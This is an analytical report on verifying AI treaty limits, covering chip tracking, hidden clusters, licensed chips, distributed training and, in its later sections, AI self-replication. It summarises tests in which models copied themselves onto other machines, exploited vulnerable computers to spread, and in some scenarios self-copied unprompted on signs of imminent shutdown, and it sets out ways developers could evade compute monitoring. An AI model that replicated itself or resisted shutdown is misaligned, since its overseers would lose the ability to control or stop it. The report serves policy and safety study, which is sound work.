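In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that Lui allegedly told manufacturers that the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, where buyers need no licence. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, for about $7.6 million. In March, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping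 Nvidia chips to China*. The co-founder pleaded not guilty.

A single cluster of 660,000 H100-equivalents at one-third utilization would complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest proposed cap, in under two months. A treaty might work better than the export controls, because the importing country would have agreed to help and inspectors could track each chip from the factory. It might also work worse, if the importing government were cheating.

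### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a hardware limit into three tasks for inspectors: preventing misuse of the chips they already monitor, ensuring that every new chip goes into a monitored facility, and finding existing chips outside those facilities.

Each of the first two tasks has a fallback. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored data centre is computing, the operator can switch it off, and the inspectors can check that it stays off. This assumes that governments have gathered their chips into monitored sites. If inspectors lose track of new chips, governments can halt production at the handful of plants that make them. Both fallbacks still work when the cap is low, although enforcement becomes more expensive as more people become able to break the cap.

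There is no such fallback for finding hidden chips, and the records are incomplete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It has matched only 15 per cent of the total to particular buildings, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

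This limit is too loose to be useful. A million H100-equivalents running at one-third of capacity would complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 35 days. The chip count also has errors on that scale. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that an April correction fixed a mistake about Oracle, which had added about a million H100-equivalents to the category of other owners.

### How small a site can an outsider find?

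Analysts identify data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but gives off 10 megawatts of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel.

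The table lists Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions alongside the time each site would need, at one-third use, to reach the lowest and highest proposed caps.

| H100-equivalents | What is visible from outside | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 8 hours | 11 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 3.5 days | 9.5 years |
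| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 5 weeks | 95 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 11 months | 950 years |

Inspectors have to find sites in the top row to protect a cap of 10^27 FLOP, and the containers to protect a cap of 10^24 FLOP. As the cap falls, there is less to see at each site and more innocent buildings look like it. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

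The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary is thin. It comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Intelligence agencies may do better with methods they don't publish.

These results also assume that nobody is trying to hide chips. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater if it met demanding conditions. No single type of sensor would reliably find such a site, but combining several would make it much harder to hide, particularly if agencies watched for construction as well as operation. Underground sites might be easier to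 detect once finished, but they would be easier to maintain and to build unnoticed.

Baker and colleagues also suggest checking the records of companies that sell the specialized parts a data centre needs besides chips, and inspecting declared buildings for hidden rooms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, recommends tracking chips instead of buildings, because inspectors can't count on spotting every building and power use reveals little about a small site. If inspectors tracked all new chips, they would have to search only once, when the treaty began, for the chips that already existed.

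### Asking a chip where it is

A trusted server can help to prove where a chip is by sending it a coded message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. A server in Kuala Lumpur could not get a reply from a chip in Shanghai, some 3,750 kilometres away, in less than 25 milliseconds.

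According to Ansari, an earlier study put the cost of such a network, with several dozen servers, below $1 million over several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It judges the method feasible at a "non-trivial cost" and useful for producing leads that inspectors would follow up in person, but warns that the method's shortcomings have had too little attention. One is that today's chips are poorly protected against physical attack. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper notes that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key a chip uses to identify itself. A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip, so it misses a developer who rents computing capacity abroad.

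The United States may soon require such checks for exported chips. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their advanced chips are and report suspected diversion (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Nvidia has said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking technology.

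*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the government up to a year to require a security mechanism, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count as one. Rehman, who has no legal training, notes that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move things beforehand. The bill as quoted also covers only chips outside the United States, so China could not use it to check that the United States was keeping to a cap.

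### Chips that need permission

After chips are counted and located, someone still has to act on the result. An alternative is to design chips to fail closed, so that they stop working without permission.

The usual proposal is offline licensing, in which a licence is a coded message that works as a temporary password. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that unlock a set amount of work, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another. One scheme that Ansari reviews would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, treats licences as a "pause button" that a central authority could press even after companies had installed the chips.

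Each licence has to allow little enough computation that the authority can refuse to renew it before a training run passes the cap. If chips renewed their licences weekly, a site with 10,000 H100s at one-third use could perform 2 × 10^24 FLOP between renewals, which is more than the lowest proposed cap. If each licence instead allowed 10^20 FLOP per chip, the site would need new licences after 10^24 FLOP, or three and a half days. But such licences would limit only the operations of individual chips, so to cap a training run the authority would also have to know which chips were working on the same model.

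Frequent renewal makes accidents more likely. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) recommends that licences last long enough, such as several days, for operators to restore a broken connection. The keys that sign the licences are also a risk. Someone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy would stop the chips for good. The suggested precautions are backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a requirement that several independent parties sign together.

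These switches could be built into a chip's firmware, the software that comes with the hardware, or into its circuits. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that a firmware update could bring a simple version to existing chips within a year if they already have certain common security features. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches* would be harder to remove because it scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling something the chip can't work without. Ansari says each circuit would need about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would use 400 million, or half a per cent of an H100. He doubts that circuits so small could also resist physical attack.

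### Rules in a sealed box

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more ambitious design that seals each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can see everything that goes in or out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases its secret keys and can destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

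The second processor can report on the chip's work without revealing the details. Processors in many enclosures could combine their records into a single signed statement, for example that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, without giving the exact figure. The states could also have the processors enforce rules. A chip might halt a run that exceeded the limit, or block the training of a model that scored too high on a test.

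The states would change the rules by issuing an update, which would need signatures from several of them. A chip that missed an update would stop. Petrie and colleagues suggest perhaps three months between updates, which the states could shorten. Three months is long for a low cap, since 10,000 H100s at one-third use would perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. The interval matters less if the rules already in the chip enforce the cap, because then it only determines how fast the states can tighten the cap.

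Petrie and colleagues also estimate that countries would keep to such an agreement if cheating gave no more than a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, racing carried at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and winning was less than about one and a half times as good as the existing balance of power. A simple calculation gives nearly the same boundary. If the balance of power is worth 1, and losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01.

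They concede that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave by producing chips without the enclosure. That would take time, and factory inspectors could see it happening, so other states would have some warning. Small states and companies that buy all their chips could not leave this way.

### Who holds the keys?

Under an ordinary treaty, an injured state must decide to punish a cheater. A built-in limit removes that step, because a cheater's fail-closed chips stop working unless others keep signing authorizations for them. But a government still has to make manufacturers fit the mechanism, inspectors have to check the factories, and somebody has to hold the signing keys.

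If one country holds the signing keys that chips need to run, it can switch off everybody else's computers. Ansari expects countries that import chips to reject this, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with its members' consent and cannot shut down their reactors remotely. Several parties could share the keys instead. If three parties must all sign, any one of them can stop the chips, and a cheater would need the help of all three. If two of the three signatures are enough, stopping the chips takes two refusals, and any two parties can override the third.

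Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in the January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later* that industrial-scale AI hardware should run only if it received three signatures every week, one from each of three international bodies. The signatures would apply to all devices, so the bodies could not stop one country's machines and let another's run. Buterin intended the system for an emergency, to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

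This makes the switch much harder to misuse against a rival, which should make it easier for governments to accept. But it also can't enforce a cap selectively. The only response to one cheating laboratory would be to stop everyone, including hospitals and weather services that rent the same machines, and signatories would hesitate to do that over a small violation. A permanent cap would need something more precise, such as the counters and rules that Petrie and colleagues propose, but those require states to trust far more complicated hardware.

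They would also have to trust whoever made it. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attackers: companies that want to save money, well-funded criminals, and governments. Security features that already exist in advanced chips could deter most companies. A government could open and alter chips in its laboratories, but altering thousands one at a time would be impractical. The greater danger is that it could insert a hidden flaw in every chip at the factory. Ansari therefore thinks treaty hardware need not be impossible to break, as long as breaking it leaves traces that inspectors can find, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use. Petrie and colleagues want the designs to be public, and sample chips to be taken apart and compared with them.

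### What is ready now

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-step scale.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Available now | Site inspections, export controls, rough power monitoring, trade data |
| Near term, needs engineering | Chip registers, location checks by software, limits on cluster size through outside equipment |
| Needs research | Trustworthy FLOP counters on chips, off-switches, sealed enclosures |
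| Speculative | Link limits built into chips, approval of training runs by several states' signatures |

The tools most needed for a treaty between rivals are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

The second part could go faster if the market keeps growing. At the present growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year, chips from the latest two years make up 84 per cent of all the capacity ever sold, so new chips with a built-in limit would soon outnumber the old ones. But the old chips, which already amount to about 20 million H100-equivalents, would still have no limit. A treaty that capped production would also slow the market's growth.

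### Training spread over many sites

Another proposal is to limit the connections between chips. Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data over very fast links. Ansari describes a proposal to restrict each chip's communication outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. The chips could still serve customers, but people could no longer combine them into a large training cluster.

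Researchers have since found ways to train with far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then exchange compressed summaries of what changed. By 2025, start-ups had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on machines in different continents. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections, joining and leaving as they liked. The model performed about as well as models of similar size trained in single data centres. Rahman puts its training at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the lowest proposed cap and a two-thousandth of the highest.

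Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a model to estimate how far this could go. It assumes a determined developer has about two years and uses only sites with home-grade internet connections and fewer than 16 H100-equivalents, the point at which monitoring starts under Scher and colleagues' treaty. The last column gives the size of an ordinary, efficiently planned training run that would produce an equally good model.

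| Target | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The losses grow quickly with scale, because many copies of a model drift apart and small sites can't hold a large one. The developer gets the benefit of 78 per cent of the operations performed at the first target and 8 per cent at the third.

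Distributed training therefore undermines a low cap but mostly not a high one. Scher and colleagues' treaty sets both its cap and its monitoring level very low, and on these figures a developer could exceed the cap with two unmonitored sites, which satellites would not find. An operation with thousands of sites is easier to detect because any one of them could expose it. Assuming each site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure each year, inspectors would discover the two-site operation 0.4 per cent of the time over two years, the 34-site operation 7 per cent of the time, and the largest one almost certainly.

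The costs above 10^26 FLOP are very uncertain. Rahman fitted the main efficiency figures to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times larger. He also assumes that the developer has enough fresh text to train on. But his finding about the lower caps depends little on extrapolation, and *Covenant-72B* did better than he had originally assumed.

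A limit on links would do little against this. The proposed limit of one gigabyte per second is 80 times the speed Rahman assumes for each site's connection. In his model, a run of 10^25 FLOP becomes prohibitively expensive, at $2.8 billion, only when the connection falls to 10 megabits per second, 1/800 of the proposed limit. Rahman also thinks capping the internet connections of suspect sites or monitoring their traffic would probably fail.

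Rahman recommends tracking chips instead. Spreading a training run across sites takes more chips than doing it in one place, so a register that covers most chips makes it hard to gather enough unnoticed. He would combine the register with rewards for whistleblowers, surprise inspections and ordinary intelligence work. He would also require sites to register according to their chips' memory as well as their speed, since memory limits the size of the model a site can hold. He concludes that these measures together would close the gap, though nobody has tried the combination.

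The most sceptical view Ansari cites, and the one he thinks advocates have to answer, is Mueller's. Mueller holds that AI computation is just distributed computing, and that controlling it would mean controlling every networked computer. The figures so far support this for runs near 10^24 FLOP, but not for large runs, which lose most of their efficiency when split into small pieces.

### Older, consumer and unfamiliar chips

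A cap on new AI chips also encourages developers to use other hardware. Older AI chips can do the same arithmetic with more machines and more electricity, so they are close substitutes that cost more to use. A cap therefore has to count older chips too, which again requires finding them.

Gaming graphics cards are weaker substitutes, but there are far more of them. *Agora* (2026) describes a system for training language models on thousands of consumer devices over the internet. In tests with a model of 1 billion parameters, training tolerated differences between machines of up to ten to one, and got worse only when fewer than about 85 per cent of them took part in an exchange. That model is very small, so the tests don't show whether thousands of volunteers' machines could work together to train a large one. MIRI says that most ordinary processors and consumer graphics chips are too weak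 to need monitoring at present, but that states will have to widen the definition as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis, so their confidence about the first two tasks applies only to AI chips.

MIRI also proposes chips that can run a finished model but can't train one, a substitute that states might welcome. A country could own many of these without coming closer to a forbidden training run. Chips that specialize in running models are already on sale, but a determined state might still manage to train on them inefficiently, so manufacturers would have to build the restriction into the chips.

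A treaty that counts chips in H100-equivalents would be hard to apply to chips that work on other principles. Brain-like, or neuromorphic, chips pass short pulses between artificial neurons and do work only when a pulse arrives. Intel's Hala Point, a research machine announced in 2024, contains 1,152 such chips with 1.15 billion neurons in total and draws at most 2,600 watts. Pulses don't translate directly into FLOP, so there would be no agreed H100-equivalent figure for the machine. The leading developers still train on graphics chips and similar processors, and a new kind of machine would need years of software work to compete. If one did, a treaty could still control it through the factories that make its chips, provided they needed the most advanced processes, as Intel's do. Some analogue designs, which compute with electric currents instead of digits, can use older processes, which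 many more plants around the world can run.

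## Can a limit on self-replication be defined, checked and made to hold by itself?

Limits on chips work best while people decide where the chips go and what runs on them. Some scientists also want a limit on AI systems that could spread or multiply without permission. They usually call it a limit on self-replication, but people use that term for three quite different processes.

### Copying, running and building

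A cap on self-replication could apply to three different things. Autonomous copying, which causes the most concern, is when a model copies its own files to another machine and starts running there without human help. A cap on this would limit how far a model can spread. Companies also routinely run more copies of a model by loading it onto more of their own chips when demand rises, and a cap on that would limit the total work that AI does. In self-building industry, machines make more machines, including the robots and factories that produce them, and a cap would limit industrial growth.

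Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, define a system as self-replicating if, without help, it creates a running, separate copy with the same functions on a device it has access to. The copy must keep working after the original is switched off, and it must be able to copy itself in turn. Moving files to another disk is therefore not enough. Copying the software around a closed model such as GPT is not enough either, because every copy would still depend on the company's server and would stop if the company turned it off.

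Running more copies is harder to define, because one set of weights (a model's parameters) can serve many users at once. If a treaty limited the number of sets in use, operators could serve more users from each. If it limited the number of conversations, they could run each one faster. The available hardware still limits the total, because every answer takes computation. A one-terabyte model fills the memory of 13 H100s, so if the million or so chips that investigators might fail to trace were all H100s, they could hold at most about 77,000 copies. A limit on running copies is therefore in effect a limit on chips or on FLOP/s, and it loosens in the same way.

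### Why growth worries people more than size

A hidden stock of 10,000 chips does not grow by itself while inspectors search for it, even if the search takes a year, but a model that copies itself keeps spreading. In the Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect that a small model spreading across cheap household devices would double its numbers within days.

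Suppose the number of copies of a self-replicating AI doubled every three days. One copy would become a million in 60 days. To stop the growth, defenders would have to clear more than a fifth of the infected devices every day. If they cleared 99 per cent at once and then stopped, the remaining copies would grow back to the original number in 20 days.

A government can bring a company back under a cap on computation by switching off its data centre, but there is no single place from which it can switch off copies of a model running on machines that nobody has listed. This is the main argument for a separate limit on self-replication. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that shutdown and monitoring stop working as safeguards once a model can replicate reliably.

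### The red line

Thousands of researchers and business leaders endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which call for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number. Chinese and Western scientists went further in March 2024, at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing. Their statement, whose signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed several red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covered exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability.

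The Beijing line limits what a system can do, even if it never does it. A July 2025 statement from the same series, issued in Shanghai, emphasised behaviour and called for red lines that consider both what a system can do and what it tends to do. That September, more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Its examples include a ban on systems that can replicate without human authorization. By early December 2026, no government had put such a ban into force.

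Past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks tracked autonomous replication as a capability that required safeguards, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study by the safety group Palisade Research. These were thresholds rather than caps, since a company could continue once it had put the safeguards in place.

### What models have done in tests

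Pan and colleagues gave 32 AI systems access to a machine prepared for the purpose and ten attempts each to replicate themselves on it. They told the systems what to achieve but not how. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier tested stronger models and reported minimal risk, but they scored component tasks, while Pan and colleagues ran the whole process. If the Beijing line covers replication on a prepared machine, models that anyone can download had crossed it by early 2025.

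Ten attempts are also too few to check compliance with a treaty. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. A model that fails all ten could still have a rate of about 26 per cent, so those failures would not show that it was under the cap.

*RepliBench*, the UK AI Security Institute's suite of 86 tasks in 20 families, divides replication into obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, installing them on new computers and staying there. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves and keeping their access. The institute judged that the models were unlikely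 to succeed in real conditions.

The UK AI Security Institute argues that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate, but it doesn't claim that a model that can do them all would succeed. The suite can therefore provide evidence that a model can't replicate only if the model fails part of it, and models' scores are rising.

Palisade Research's test, published in May 2026, used target computers with deliberate weaknesses. According to tportal's *AI modeli sami provaljivali u računala i širili se bez ljudske pomoći*, a Croatian news report, the larger of two Alibaba Qwen models copied itself in 19 per cent of attempts and the smaller in 33 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent, but both were installing Qwen models because their own weights are not public. By Pan and colleagues' definition, that isn't self-replication.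 Any further copying by the models Claude installed would also have succeeded at Qwen's rate, not at 81 per cent. In one run, a Qwen model given a single instruction spread through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

Anthropic's experiments in October used much cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day, which a single chatbot user can get through in an afternoon.

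Zhou and Freeman then tested copying on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model from Z.ai, was the only open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the full sequence. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that the machines required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on success in the real world. It also reports that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server, because the imitation devices were too small for it, so switching off that server would have stopped the spread. This result also falls short of Pan and colleagues' definition.

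Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate. They also found that later generations of copies did better when they could use notes from earlier ones. Success at the set-up task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent. A test of a single generation may therefore understate what a model could do.

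### From a prepared test to lasting spread

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what the headline said. The researchers' own software had started the programs and told them to spread. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, similarly compared the test environments in Palisade's study to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He still thought the study was probably the first time a model had exploited weaknesses to copy itself to a new server. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems.

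The critics are right that these tests say little about lasting spread. A disease spreads only if each patient infects more than one other person on average, and a model likewise spreads only if each copy makes more than one working copy before somebody removes it. The tests measure how often an attempt succeeds, but not how many attempts a copy would get. If every later copy succeeded as often as the original, the scores imply these minimums:

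| Model copying itself | Success per attempt | Attempts each copy needs for the population to grow |
|---|---|---|
| 123 billion parameters, Pan and colleagues' test | 70% | more than 1.4 |
| Smaller Qwen model, Palisade's test | 33% | more than 3 |
| Larger Qwen model, Palisade's test | 19% | more than 5.3 |
| 14 billion parameters, Pan and colleagues' test | 10% | more than 10 |

Palisade's test was the harder of the two, because its models had to break into their targets. The missing number probably varies enormously between machines. On a monitored company network, a copy may not get even one attempt, since O'Reilly expects defenders to notice each 100-gigabyte transfer. A TV box whose owner never updates it might host a copy for months. The UK institute's 2025 finding that models are weak at keeping their access is the nearest thing to evidence on this.

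Evidence is mixed on whether a model would try to replicate without being told to. Pan and colleagues built scenarios in which a model came across signs that people were about to shut it down, and some models copied themselves without being instructed to. The UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. The Palisade study explains the difference by noting that specific situations usually trigger the behaviour.

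### Would it bind, and could anyone check it?

A limit on autonomous copying would restrain how widely a model spreads, but not how capable it becomes. A developer could obey it while training ever larger models and running them on every chip it owned. The limit also would not stop a person from installing a model on a thousand machines by hand, which produces the same thousand copies. A treaty would have to forbid unauthorized copying by people too, which in practice means controlling who holds the weights.

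The Beijing version, which forbids the ability itself, would restrict much more than copying. Pan and colleagues found that only models scoring above a certain level on a general test replicated successfully, and that success correlated most closely with reasoning, language and following instructions. Customers pay for models that can install software and fix what goes wrong. A model that does this well can probably install itself, so it would be hard to remove one skill and leave the other.

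Checking a limit on self-replication is even harder than defining it, because copying leaves little trace. The strongest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Sending that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, and a small, 13-gigabyte model takes under two minutes. On the internet, the larger transfer looks much like 140 hours of high-quality video.

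O'Reilly's objection about noise applies to monitored networks. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports the same view from other specialists, who expect a transfer of hundreds of gigabytes to stand out on a company's network. But a foreign inspector would not see this traffic, so a treaty would rely on every network owner to notice and report it. Many of the machines most at risk belong to people who have never looked at their network traffic.

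Inspectors would have an easier job with the largest models. Nolan reports that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, such a model would fill the memory of more than 60 H100s, so a copy could run only where somebody had gathered that many chips, and inspectors could look for the site. A closed model's developer can also slow theft by limiting how much data leaves the building. At 10 gigabytes a day, a 5-terabyte model would take 500 days to steal.

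Small models face neither obstacle. Even if inspectors could recognize a copy, monthly visits would be too infrequent, because one copy would become about a thousand in a month if the number doubled every three days.

### Who would want to break it?

In one respect, autonomous copying is easier to ban by treaty than anything else considered so far, because a government would have little to gain by cheating. If it released a model nobody could control, copies would soon turn up on its own citizens' machines, so a rival's breach would not give it much reason to do the same. This makes the ban more like a coordination game than a prisoner's dilemma, except for a state that thought it could aim such a model at an enemy.

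But people outside government could also break the ban. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that people with few resources may soon be able to release self-replicating agents deliberately. Criminals are not parties to the treaty and lose nothing when it fails.

Nobody has established a way to build the limit into the software. Developers can train a model to refuse to copy itself, but once its weights are public, others can remove such safeguards quickly and cheaply, as the UK AI Security Institute notes of open models in general. A program that checks for permission before it runs has the same weakness, because whoever has the program can delete the check. Encrypting the weights so that only approved chips could read them would be much stronger, but enforcement would then depend on the chips rather than the software.

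### Machines that build machines

The amount of hardware available limits how much total work AI can do. Self-building industry would remove that limit, because AI-run factories could make chips, power stations and the robots to build more factories.

American factories add about $2.6 trillion of value a year using about $5.4 trillion worth of buildings and equipment. If all of that value went into expanding them, and machines did the work that people do now, their stock of buildings and equipment would double in roughly two years, by a rough calculation. Doubling would take longer if mines or power lines held it up, and less time if AI ran the factories better than people do. Much faster growth is physically possible, since a population of fruit flies can double in days.

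No country has a self-replicating industry yet, which would make a limit easier to agree on but harder to write. If the rule banned production without people, a firm could comply by employing a few. A cap on output, such as the number of robots a country builds each year, would apply whether people or machines did the building. Inspectors could also check it more easily than a limit on software copying, because factories are large, need a lot of power and take months to build. If the stock of robots took a year or two to double, inspectors would still detect a violation early enough to matter.

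A limit on self-replication would be hard to sustain because countries would be tempted to break it. An economy that doubled every year would be about 1,000 times as large after ten years, while one growing at 3 per cent would be about a third larger. A country that kept to the limit while its rival broke it would fall behind in all industrial production, including weapons. The cap would need the same mutual checks and credible response to violations as a cap on training, though countries would have more time to use them.

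### Microbes that need feeding

Biologists have built a limit on replication into living things and measured how well it holds. Engineered bacteria may escape from a laboratory or factory and multiply, so designers make them depend on something not available in nature. The usual benchmark, from US National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines, is that fewer than one cell in 100 million should survive without it.

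In 2015, George Church's group at Harvard and Farren Isaacs's at Yale reported far better results in two *Nature* papers. Both groups started with a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* whose genetic code they could extend, and redesigned some of its essential proteins to require a synthetic amino acid. Without it, the cells could not make those proteins and died. A chance mutation could remove a single dependence, so both groups combined several. Church's group grew about a trillion cells and found no survivors after two weeks, which puts the survival rate at least 10,000 times below the NIH benchmark. Isaacs's group found no survivors among about 100 billion cells.

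A cap on AI replication lacks this kind of evidence, and the bacterium's design doesn't carry over to files. The bacterium can't find the synthetic amino acid in soil or water, but a model needs only electricity and an ordinary computer with enough memory, which it could find almost anywhere. The failure rate also measures escape by random mutation, whereas a programmer or a capable model can read the code and remove the restriction on purpose. Testing a trillion random changes doesn't show how long that would take. Once somebody had done it, everyone else could copy the altered file.

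A renewable licence for chips is the closest equivalent of the nutrient, because a copy that reached an unlicensed chip would not run. But neither the AI chips already sold nor the TV boxes need a licence.

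## What does combining several limits achieve, and how long would it last?

The biologists gave their bacteria several dependences so that each would back up the others. Proposals for AI treaties also combine several limits, but usually because each makes up for a weakness in another. A cap on training computation stops binding as algorithms improve, so some proposals add limits on research. A register of chips helps inspectors check compliance with the cap but gives no one a reason to comply, so the proposals add sanctions.

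Each additional limit that a treaty needs adds a way for it to fail. If a treaty needs five limits to hold, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding, all five will hold only 59 per cent of the time. Methods of detecting violations work more like the bacteria's dependences, and each one added strengthens the treaty. Three independent methods that each catch half of all violations together catch 87.5 per cent.

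### The draft treaty, part by part

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

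| Part of the treaty | Condition it mainly serves | Who must enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| No training above 10^24 FLOP, and no further training of older models above 10^23 | Binding | Each government, within its borders |
| Approval and monitoring of runs above 10^22 FLOP | Verifiable | American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, all in declared sites | Verifiable | Each government, with the others checking |
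| Tracking of new chips from the factory | Verifiable | The technical body and the countries that make chips |
| Limits on research | Binding | A national agency in each country |
| Sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, force | Self-enforcing | Any member |

The main cap is a third of the computation DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed it, and their developers had published many of them. Governments can't recall a published model, so the treaty limits further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP, which is meant to rule out large improvements.

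Before a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show the technical body its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could also test the finished models. If models trained with the same amount of computation kept getting better, the body would know that algorithms were improving despite the treaty. Its director could then lower the cap at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council agreed to keep it.

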